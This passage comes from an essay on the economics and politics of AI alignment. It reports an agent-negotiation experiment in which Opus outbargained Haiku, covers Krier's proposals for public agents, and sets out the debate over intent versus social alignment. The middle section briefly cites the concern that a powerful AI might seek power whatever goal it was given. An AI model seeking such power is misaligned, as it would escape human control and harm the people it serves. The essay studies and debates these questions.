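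For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. The experiment was small and its volunteers came from one company, but it suggests that people with weaker agents may not notice they are getting worse deals.

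Krier expects agents to become so cheap that a billionaire's will be no better than anyone else's, as is already true of phones. Until then, he proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents, as the state provides public defenders. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that unequal access to agents is unlikely to be solved easily. It also notes that personal agents could reduce other inequalities, especially the imbalance of power between online platforms and their users.

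Equally capable agents would still represent people with unequal resources. Krier himself gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash immediately. The result also depends on who holds the right at the start. If the farmer had no right to clean air, he would have to pay the factory to stop polluting, and he might not be able to afford it.

Krier accepts that agents cannot remove the need to choose these starting rights collectively. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He also leaves the state to enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic harm, since nobody can usefully bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen. For some community decisions, he would replace bargaining with votes of equal weight. His proposal could settle many small disputes without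 legislation, but the most important ones would still require social choices.

### Which kind of alignment should come first

If direct alignment depends on institutions to control its externalities, the order in which researchers solve the two problems matters. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving alignment with individual users first would make social alignment harder. "Intent alignment" means that an AI tries to do what a particular person wants, which is close to direct alignment. The argument has three steps:

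1. People have conflicting aims, so AI systems that serve them faithfully will also conflict.
2. Very capable systems would act too fast for human institutions to settle these conflicts.
3. People who controlled such systems would gain power and would have reason to block any form of social alignment that took it away.

The opposing case is that direct alignment is a precondition for social alignment. Korinek and Balwit's account implies that a developer who can't reliably convey any goal to a system can't reliably convey society's goals either. One commenter on the essay adds that some researchers think a sufficiently powerful AI trained by current methods might seek power whatever goal it was given. The essay's author replies that this problem affects social alignment just as much. That is true, but it also means research on the problem would help with both kinds of alignment.

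Another commenter suggests that a thoughtful, altruistic team could use an AI aligned with its intentions to work out how to combine people's moral views. This assumes that such a team is the first to build one and that everyone else can trust the team. A third commenter claims that strong intent alignment already includes social alignment, because every request implicitly asks the system not to disrupt society. The author answers that many people want things that harm others. A fraudster who asks for help with a scam is not implicitly asking the AI to protect the victims.

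The case for focusing mainly on social alignment is stronger if direct alignment will progress anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to make systems that do what their customers ask, whereas Korinek and Balwit warn that social alignment may be an afterthought. But if direct alignment turns out to be much harder than companies expect, moving researchers away from it could result in powerful systems that serve nobody.

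It is also unclear how much of social alignment is a technical problem. If researchers learn to align AI with any chosen principal, a government could use the same methods to make a system follow its laws. The remaining problems would be political, such as deciding what to ask of the system and persuading those who already control powerful AI to accept that decision. Technical work could still make the decision easier to enforce, for example by finding ways to verify that a system follows a law without relying on its operator's word.

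The argument about power also depends on who has access to such systems. One commenter proposes spreading them widely so that no small group can dominate, while another thinks wide availability might be a reason to withhold a solution to intent alignment. The essay's author expects something between wide distribution and control by a single careful group. Several powerful operators could then each have a loyal system and a reason to resist rules the others wanted.
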